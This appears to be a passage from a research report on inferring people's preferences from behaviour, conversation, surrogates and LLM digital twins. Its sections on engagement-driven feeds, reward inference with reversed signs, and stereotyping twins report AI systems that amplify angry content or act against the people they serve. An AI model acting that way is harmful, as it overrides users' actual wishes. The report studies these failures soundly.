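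The fourth trip resolves most of the uncertainty because it is the first where the explanations predict different choices. A fifth trip like it would raise the belief to 98%. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite a more general result by Cao and colleagues that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity of the reward function.

But the assistant doesn't set the fares, and it may have to wait a long time for a trip on which the plane is cheaper. It could instead ask, "Would you still take the train if flying were cheaper?" If the traveller's answers are as reliable as their choices, a "yes" also moves the belief to 88.1%, before the assistant has booked anything. The question might also turn up an explanation on neither list, such as that the traveller lives next to the station.

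### Telling wants from mistakes

In that example, the assistant already knew how reliably the traveller chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that must also learn this from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases, forgetfulness and bad planning. The machine sees only the actions that the two produce together.

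For a traveller who always takes the train, all of these pairs fit:

- The traveller dislikes flying and chooses well.
- The traveller loves flying and always picks what they want least.
- The traveller wants nothing and takes trains regardless.
- The traveller wants, at every moment, exactly what they are doing, and never makes a mistake.

The noisy-choice formula also allows for a traveller who loves flying but usually takes the train. If the plane has a value of 2, the train has a value of 0, and β is −1, the chance of taking the train is again 0.881. Since the formula depends only on β multiplied by value, reversing the sign of both changes no prediction on any trip. Offering a cheap flight could distinguish a traveller who wants to save money from one who dislikes flying, but no fare can distinguish someone who dislikes flying and chooses well from someone who loves flying and tends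 to choose what they like less. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can't work out what someone wants by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do. They measure the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function must reproduce the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. "Wants nothing and does this" adds only a line or two of program to the behaviour, so it is close to the simplest pair possible.

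A realistic description of a person needs a longer program because it has to include the size of each bias. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A machine that looks for the shortest program will therefore tend to settle on one of the absurd descriptions. Even if it found the realistic pair, the same pair with both signs reversed would be only a few characters longer.

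It can be proved, given a reasonable choice of programming language, that the absurd pairs are simple and that a pair and its reversal are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples of how much people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, within them, and even with the order of the questions. The sign-reversal problem is serious even if the conjecture is wrong, because a machine that makes this mistake will work against the person it is meant to serve.

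People nevertheless work out each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation, and hope that a few modest ones will be enough to infer the rest from data. For instance, assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance rules out the explanation that the traveller loves flying but never flies. A machine could also assume that people err more when a choice is complicated or unfamiliar, as Beshears and colleagues' list suggests, and give those choices less weight as evidence of what people want.

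Stated preferences narrow the possibilities further. If the traveller says "I hate flying", the explanation in which they love it requires them to misreport their wishes as well as act against them. Ruling out that explanation still depends on assuming that people usually mean roughly what they say, as almost everyone already does. Without that assumption, we couldn't rule out a planner that reverses every statement as well as every wish, because speech is behaviour too.

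Some researchers try to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer the reward function directly from behaviour, even when the behaviour is badly flawed. Supervised training needs examples labelled with the right answer, so somebody must already know what the people in them wanted, perhaps because a researcher gave them a goal or asked them.

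### When the assumed model of choice is wrong

Suppose a traveller who would rather not have insurance leaves a pre-ticked insurance box ticked on three trips. An assistant compares two hypotheses, that the traveller wants insurance and that they would rather not have it. Under each, the preferred option is worth 2 more than the other, and β = 1. Each insured trip then multiplies the odds that the traveller wants insurance by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the odds start even, they are about 400 to 1 after three trips, so the assistant wrongly concludes, with near certainty, that the traveller wants insurance.

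The noisy-choice model allows for mistakes but assumes that each one is independent of the others. When a ticked box leads someone to make the same mistake every time, the model treats the repetition as evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Evans and colleagues in which systematic human biases cause this kind of error.

Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors in the assumed model are harmless. They count an error as harmless if the machine still learns a reward function equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They prove that this happens only when the person behaves exactly as the assumed model would predict for some equivalent reward function. A wrong value of β meets this condition, because it has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. The ticked box doesn't, because it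 makes the person behave like someone with the opposite preference. *Supervised Reward Inference* summarises their work as showing that an incorrect model of choice almost always leads to an incorrect reward function.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is more reassuring about small errors. It covers demonstrators whose behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one, such as people who are slightly mistaken about the task or noisier than the machine assumes. The learned reward function then performs about as well in new settings as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual error from limited data. The demonstrator's own loss from a mismatch in noise grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch causes little loss. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's stricter result, because their test requires an exactly equivalent answer,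 while the 2026 analysis measures how much performance is lost. Neither result is reassuring about the insurance example, where the reward function that fits the behaviour is far from the true one.

An error in β can distort an assistant's confidence even when the assistant picks the right explanation. If the traveller's real β is 0.5, the expensive train journey should make the assistant 73% confident that the traveller dislikes flying, but an assistant that assumes β = 1 will be 88% confident. If it uses its confidence to decide when to ask, it will ask too rarely.

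The machine may also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. If the cheap flight on the fourth trip had sold out, a traveller who only wanted to save money would also have taken the train, so the machine should have kept its belief at 50%. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found this kind of error can be catastrophic.

More accurate models of people reduce errors in inferring what they want. Skalse and Abate's review mentions experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward function, and the errors shrank as the model improved. Other researchers have built models that include risk aversion, or the kind of impatience that leads someone to book an early train and then stay in bed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops another assumption, that people behave the same way over time. Someone new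 to a route might fly twice before discovering the fast train. A method that treats all their trips alike will take the two flights as evidence that they prefer flying, even though they had not yet tried the train.

### Learning from conversations

Chat assistants can also learn from how users react to their answers. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that when a user gives feedback, the next response will on average satisfy them more than the previous one. This can fail in a particular conversation because the assistant may misread the feedback, the user's goals may change, or the message may not be feedback at all. For example, a user who responds to an itinerary with "not that early" is giving feedback, but one who responds with "now find me a hotel" is moving on to the next task.

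*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on users' follow-up messages, without anyone having to rate answers or reply to questions. In one example, a user who wants only "yes" or "no" asks whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and objects. The model works out how it would have answered if it had seen the objection first, and is then trained towards that answer.

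How much this helps seems to depend on the task. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They tested whether a model improves when it learns from the content of users' feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative. The model improved on a set of short questions but not on a set of longer, more complex ones. One plausible reason is that a user who writes "that's not what I meant" gives little indication of which part of a long answer was wrong. Conversation logs also don't record the dissatisfaction of users who close the window without complaining.

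### What engagement reveals

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, use behaviour to infer what very large numbers of people want. They learn mostly from engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped somebody would take them away.

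Their mathematical model splits a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to leave. Its interest survives each item with probability $q$. While that interest lasts, an item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average, and the time it takes could have brought the user $W$ elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items viewed, $T$, and the expected net benefit, $S$, are

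$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the ones they viewed because they couldn't stop. The numbers below are invented, with $\bar{v}$ = 1.5 and $W$ = 1.

| Content | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Interest lasts 5 items, no impulsive viewing | 5 | 2.5 |
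| Interest lasts 6 items, no impulsive viewing | 6 | 3.0 |
| Interest lasts 5 items, $p$ = 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Interest lasts 5 items, $p$ = 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Interest lasts 5 items, $p$ = 0.75 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

When a platform raises the average session from five items to six, the user's benefit may have risen to 3.0 or fallen to 1.5, and the platform can't tell which from session length. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions get longer until a visit is no longer worth it and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ varies, sessions are longest exactly where the user's net benefit reaches zero. In the example, this happens at $p$ = 0.71, with sessions of 7.5 items. The platform in their model has no profit motive. It aims to make users happy and fails only because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they want.

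Siding with the thoughtful self is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and no one could confirm it from a viewing log. Someone who enjoyed an unplanned evening of videos might reject it. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement can still be useful in the model, since maximising it comes close to maximising the user's benefit if nothing on offer is very hard to put down and the items are about equally valuable.

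They suggest that platforms test this by asking some users how worthwhile a session was, or how long they had meant to stay. If longer sessions go with better ratings, the platform can trust its logs. Surveys produce far less data than logs, but the platform needs only enough answers to learn how to interpret everyone else's behaviour. An assistant could do the same by asking its user a few questions early on about why they made certain past bookings.

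### Engagement compared with what users say

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence directly. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

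Users rated the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking slightly higher than the most recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its selection of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted in general and a misleading one on politics. The tweets Twitter selected also expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones.

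Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty, by that person's own answers. Compared with Twitter's selection, the new top ten contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and fewer attacks on political opponents. Nearly all of the reduction in attacks came from removing those aimed at the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Some people want to hear their opponents criticised, and ranking by stated preference keeps those tweets. The new ranking could only draw on the same twenty or so tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. Nobody used the new feed, so the study can't show whether people would still be happier with it after a month.

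*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) has young adults browse a mock feed of eight posts, then divide a fixed number of coins among the kinds of content they would like to see more of. It records a gap when someone engages with low-quality news but gives that category one coin or none. People asked about one tweet at a time can say yes to all of them, whereas a fixed number of coins forces them to set priorities, as limited space does in a real feed.

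Some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence of what people want than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts those users could see. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, but at −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm promoted.

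People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. Replies barely correlated with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to posts they object to. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply may bring the user more of what made them angry. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on likes, reposts and replies come from only 149 people. In a replication, the values the algorithm promoted again correlated negatively with Democrats' values (−0.20), but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04).

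Following an account or reposting something is more deliberate than sending a quick reply, and it seems to be better evidence of what a person values.

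## How accurately can a relative or a language model predict one person's preferences?

Close relatives correctly predict which treatment a patient would choose about two times out of three, and a statistical model has done slightly better on one such question. Language models can predict many of a person's survey answers when given a long interview with that person or many of their earlier answers. Given only the person's age, race, gender and politics, the models do little better than predicting the most common answer for everyone.

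### Patients who cannot be asked

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, a surrogate, usually a relative, makes medical decisions for them. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. These patients can't confirm whether the surrogate chose correctly, so researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still decide for themselves and compare their choices with their relatives' predictions.

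*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Guessing at random between accepting and refusing a treatment would be correct 50% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than others. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, with individual results ranging from 33% to 100%.

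Shalowitz and colleagues also found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate. Asking did help couples and friends in the experiments, but those couples discussed the exact statements on the test. A family's conversation about not wanting to "end up on machines" may leave open whether the patient would accept a ventilator for a week to get over pneumonia. The evidence on discussion is also mixed. The dementia review includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with higher accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about their values.

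Some researchers have proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate which treatments a patient who can't communicate would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007, the year Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, and credits the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. Rid and Wendler suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. The model would learn which characteristics go with which choices, then estimate how likely someone with the patient's characteristics is to want a given treatment.

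Starke and colleagues built the first patient preference predictor that uses machine learning (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). They had data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, including whether each would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version of the model used demographics, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third also used details of the person's own preferences. All three predicted the answer better than the participants' partners did, and the best result was 70.6%.

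This result comes from a single yes-or-no question, where accuracy depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, for example, predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time without using any information about individuals. The comparison with partners is more informative because their predictions were for the same question and the same people.

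Critics of the statistical predictor argue that treating a patient according to what similar people want does not respect that patient's own values, even if the prediction is right. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a language model trained further on material from or about the individual patient. They answer the objections to it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They have not yet completed and tested a full prototype, but they expect it to work, partly because language models predict people's views on other subjects fairly well.

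Some problems with group data would remain even if a model used personal data. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects both historical mistrust of medicine and cultural differences. Medical records show only whether there is an order, so a model trained on them would predict the same wish to be resuscitated for someone who wants it and for someone who never signed an order because they didn't trust the hospital. Records also tend to document the preferences of marginalised patients less fully, so the model has less evidence about the patients for whom group averages are most misleading.

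### Is there a stable preference to predict?

In *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons* (2014), the psychiatrist and bioethicist Scott Kim objects to judging surrogates mainly by how accurately they predict. Kim points out that when researchers ask people the same question about treatment again later, they give the same answer only about 60 to 80% of the time. Compared with that, a relative's 68% accuracy looks much less like a failure.

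A simplified calculation shows how much room for improvement this leaves. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it with probability $q$ each time, independently of what they answered before. Two of their answers then match with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If answers match 80% of the time, $q$ is about 0.89, so someone who knew each person's usual answer would predict correctly 89% of the time. If answers match only 60% of the time, the limit is 72%. A good predictor can match a person's answer more often than the person's own second answer would, because the prediction doesn't vary at random. But people may differ in how consistent they are. If some always give the same answer and the rest answer at random, the limit falls to the matching rate, 60% or 80%. So at the lower end of Kim's range, relatives are already at or close to the limit, while at the upper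 end a better predictor could be 12 to 21 percentage points more accurate than they are.

This calculation treats every change as noise, but some patients really change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict. It argues that this unpredictability limits relatives as much as computers, so it is no reason to prefer relatives. Both are limited, but a relative who visited last week may know about a change of mind that a model trained on ten years of emails would miss. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictions from older data on people who are close to losing the capacity to decide, by comparing each prediction with what the person wants shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards.

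Kim also argues that some people have no preference to predict. They may never have thought about artificial feeding, for example, and would make up their mind only after talking to a doctor. A predictor could give a probability near 50% both for such a person and for someone with a firm view that the data don't reveal. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can know for certain what such a patient would have wanted, but argue that doctors still have to decide and should use whichever available method gives the best approximation. This is a fair defence of using a predictor, but it doesn't justify calling the output the patient's preference.

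Kim's third objection is about who has the authority to decide. Many people want someone they trust to decide for them, whether or not that person would predict their choices accurately. In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) asked 618 people online and 50 older people, many of them from retirement homes, to rank ways of making a vital treatment decision for a patient who can't make it. Both groups' first choice was a surrogate chosen by the patient, and their second was a decision the family made together. A statistical rule that followed the majority of similar patients was among the least popular options. In a second study with 64 families, chosen surrogates, legally assigned ones and families deciding together were about equally accurate, so people lose little accuracy by getting the kind of surrogate they want.

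A predictor could advise the surrogate without replacing them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates supported the idea. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. Many of the 26 also thought that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. Patients may disagree, since most patients in earlier research cared more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their families stress.

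Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that avoids much of this dispute. A model could draft someone's advance directive, the document that records which treatments they would want, while that person is still well enough to correct it. This would save the person some effort, and they would still decide what the document says.

### Computer models compared with friends and spouses

Before language models became common, computers could make some predictions about people more accurately than their friends could. In *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell used a statistical model to predict volunteers' personalities from the pages they had liked on Facebook. The model learned from tens of thousands of other volunteers how likes relate to answers on a personality questionnaire. Its predictions correlated at 0.56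 with people's descriptions of themselves, compared with 0.49 for a Facebook friend's judgement. It needed about ten likes to match a colleague's accuracy and about 300 to match a spouse's.

The model predicted traits of individuals, not just groups, but traits such as extraversion tell an assistant little about which train someone wants. The comparison also somewhat favoured the model, because the researchers trained it on the same questionnaire they used to score it, while friends filled in a shorter version.

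In *Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019), Yeomans, Shah and colleagues had people and a simple recommender system predict how funny someone else would find a set of jokes. The system, which had learned from many other people's ratings, was more accurate than strangers, friends and family. Participants were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they found another person's way of choosing easier to understand.

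In both studies, the computer had much less information about the person than a friend or spouse did, but far more about how tastes go together across thousands of people.

### Simulating one person with a language model

A language model can also imitate a particular person if it gets a description of them along with the question, which researchers call a digital twin. The largest study built on interviews is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). Its latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives, work, health and politics. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and took it again two weeks later.

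Park and colleagues gave the model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 survey questions. They withheld each answer it was predicting and excluded 27 further questions that were nearly the same as ones asked in the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
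| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A model given someone's age, gender, race and politics answered about one more question in a hundred correctly than a rule that used no information about the person. Given both the interview and the survey answers, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between that rule's accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. It was predicting individual differences, since a rule that ignores them can get at most 59.3% of answers right.

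An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which Earp and colleagues cite as the model's accuracy. The figure is the model's accuracy divided by how often people repeat their own answers, so it does not mean that the model got 85% of the answers right. The best result in the table would give a ratio of about 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would already give 75%.

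More information about a person didn't improve all of the model's predictions. Participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Predictions that everyone would make the average choice were off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was off by 0.27 with demographic facts and by 0.29 with the interview and survey. People's own choices changed by only 0.21 between sessions, so the model missed stable differences between people.

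Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report much weaker results. They used an existing group of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. An earlier study had found that digital twins built from the same answers were about 72% accurate, but had not compared them with predictions based on demographic facts alone. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with these people, on subjects from luxury goods to sharing news, and compared their answers with their digital twins' answers on 164 measures.

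| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close a prediction is to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Adding hundreds of a person's answers to 14 demographic facts did not reliably improve the model's accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures how well the model predicts who will answer higher than others.

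Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model given their demographics might predict 3 for both, and one given their full answers might predict 3 and 5. Both models miss each rating by one point, but only the second correctly ranks who feels less in control. An advertiser choosing whom to target would benefit from that ranking. An assistant with one user needs that user's actual answer, which the second model predicts no more accurately than the first.

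The twins were not much better at predicting group averages. Their mean answer differed from the real mean by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly as accurate as surveying ten people.

Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. But Peng and colleagues also tried newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, and performance stayed modest. A more likely reason for the gap between the two studies is how closely the personal data related to the questions. Park and colleagues had a model check 200 of the interviews and found that they stated the answer to 10.5% of the survey questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For the money games, where extra data didn't help, the interviews gave any basis for an inference in only 5.5% of cases. Peng and colleagues deliberately tested unfamiliar situations, in which old answers are less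 likely to be relevant. (Three of Park's group also co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, after the study's first analyses.)

Either kind of data is far better than what most assistants have. *Synthetic Personalities*, a 2026 paper on the same technique, notes that researchers have rarely built twins from the untidy records companies already hold, such as loyalty-card data. A travel assistant with six past bookings and a billing address probably has data closer to the demographic rows of these tables than to the interview rows.

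### Stereotypes, sameness and false confidence

Each twin was a model given hundreds of one person's answers. Peng and colleagues compared the twin's answers with the person's real answers and with those of a model given only the person's demographic facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twin's answers were 0.25 away from the person's and 0.13 away from the demographic model's. Despite the personal data, each twin behaved mostly like a typical member of the person's demographic group.

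The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 measures. This is easy to miss, because predicting near the middle for everyone keeps the average error low. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which had models fill in personality questionnaires as particular people, concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual. In many of its tests, the models' answers stayed close to the population average or to the models' default answers.

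Richer data reduces both problems. In Park and colleagues' study, answers predicted from demographics had 70% of the spread of real answers, compared with 87% for answers predicted using the interview and survey. Simulations built from demographics matched a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Simulations that used the interview and survey matched the generic one 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. They also matched the real person slightly more often than they matched a prediction from that person's demographics, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found.

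Simulated people's views also fit their politics too closely. The average correlation between participants' attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26, but it was 0.57 when the model simulated them from demographic facts, and 0.38 even with the richest data. An assistant might infer from a user's Green vote that they want the train, vegetarian meals and a hotel with a sustainability certificate, when in fact they support the party for its housing policy and love flying.

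The errors are larger for some groups than others. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for the Pew Research Center that digital twins estimated American public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. The companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal. These group-level errors carry over to individuals. If a model estimates that nearly everyone in a group wants something, that estimate gives it no reason to check with the one in five who doesn't.

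Some errors have a consistent direction. Peng and colleagues' twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they represented and found targeted advertising less intrusive. An assistant that guesses how its user feels about automation could easily make the same mistake and automate more than the user wants. The twins also tended to correctly answer factual questions that people got wrong, such as how certain fees work. A twin like that would choose the cheapest fare after reading all the conditions, even if its user would have missed the luggage fee and been annoyed about it later.

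A model's predictions can be consistent even when they are inaccurate. When Park and colleagues ran the Claude simulations a second time, the simulations repeated their own answers far more consistently than participants did. If a developer asks a model the same question twenty times and gets twenty identical answers, that doesn't prove the user's preference is clear. It shows that the model's answers are stable, but they may be based on a stereotype.

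### Is a model's guess like perspective-taking?

A language model that guesses what its user wants is like the people in Eyal and colleagues' experiments who imagined instead of asking, because it gets no new information from the user. Information theory has a result about this, the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be what the user wants, $Y$ the evidence the model has about this user, and $Z$ anything the model works out from that evidence. If the evidence is the only connection between the user's wishes and the model's conclusions, then

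$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, further reasoning about the same data can't add information about the user. If nothing in the request, the calendar or past bookings reflects the fact that the user has a meeting in Lyon at ten, the model can't discover it by thinking for longer, or by writing a vivid account of the user's Thursday.

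But the inequality limits only how much information the evidence contains, and a model may use much less than that. For example, one of Park and colleagues' survey questions asks whether the person has a supervisor at work. Someone who mentions in the interview that they are a full-time student hasn't answered it, but a model can use the fact that students often have no job to infer that the person probably has no supervisor. Reasoning makes information already in the interview usable. Similarly, when Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, an older model, with Claude Opus 5.5 and kept the data the same, accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

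Training a model on thousands of other people's answers also helps it use personal data, but doesn't replace that data. Park and colleagues started with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, which correctly predicted 69.0% of people's answers from their interviews and surveys. After they trained it on how other participants had answered the same questions, its accuracy on new people rose to 75.2%. With the same kind of training but only demographic facts about each person, it reached 62.2%.

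The main difference between a model and someone who projects their own preferences onto others is that the model can draw on the recorded preferences of a great many people, rather than a single case. Those records can show that train travellers from Brussels often book late, even if no single person would guess it. Computers using Facebook likes and joke ratings had an advantage over friends for the same reason.

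Models do have something like an egocentric starting point, though, which is the answer they would give without any information about the user. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to this default (0.18 on the same scale) than to those of the people they were imitating (0.25). The twins adjusted too little from the default, like people who fall back on their own view when trying to take someone else's. An assistant that relies on such a default will book the wrong ticket for a user with unusual preferences.

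A model can predict a person's answers nearly as well from part of a two-hour interview as from all of it. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. Whether the information bears on the question matters more than how much of it there is. The paragraphs people wrote about themselves didn't help the model predict their survey answers, presumably because someone who writes that they love nature and their family has said little about taxes or the courts. Similarly, one sentence about the meeting at ten would help a model plan the user's trip to Lyon more than the user's life story would.

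## Can people say what they want when asked?

People can usually say what matters to them, especially when shown specific options, but they are worse at explaining why they chose something. Their answers also depend on how they are asked and how much they know about the subject. Even Eyal and colleagues, whose experiments favoured asking, acknowledge that people may lie or may not "know their own minds". A traveller has little reason to lie to an assistant about trains, so the bigger problem is that they may not know what they want.

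### Reasons people give for their choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. They asked passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

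The stockings were identical, so people had no real difference in quality to report. They may understand their choices better when the options differ. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is easy to notice and sounds like a sensible reason. A traveller who took the train because an employer paid for it will probably say so, but one who took it because the booking site listed it first will probably say that trains are comfortable. An assistant that asked the second traveller about past bookings would then record a preference for comfort that did not affect the choice.

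### How the question changes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students about pairs of imaginary bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

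Someone with a fixed ranking of the bets would ask more for the one they had chosen. But 127 of the students asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Few students chose the riskier bet and then asked more for the safer one, so carelessness can't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and then adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more.

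The reversals became less common when the researchers let 14 other students play for real money and reminded them of their earlier answers before they made their final decisions. Even then, students who chose the safer bet asked more for the riskier one in 56% of cases, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Afterwards, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer bet three times and also asked more for the riskier one three times. The student was satisfied with both sets of answers.

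Many psychologists conclude from results like these that people often construct a preference while answering, instead of recalling one they already have. If so, neither the choice nor the price is the student's "true" preference, and an assistant should ask in a form close to the decision it has to make. If it has to pick a train, it will probably learn more by asking the user to choose between two trains than by asking for a maximum budget, because a budget question may make the user think about money more than they would when choosing a ticket. This extrapolates from gambling, since Lichtenstein and Slovic did not study travel or assistants.

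### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

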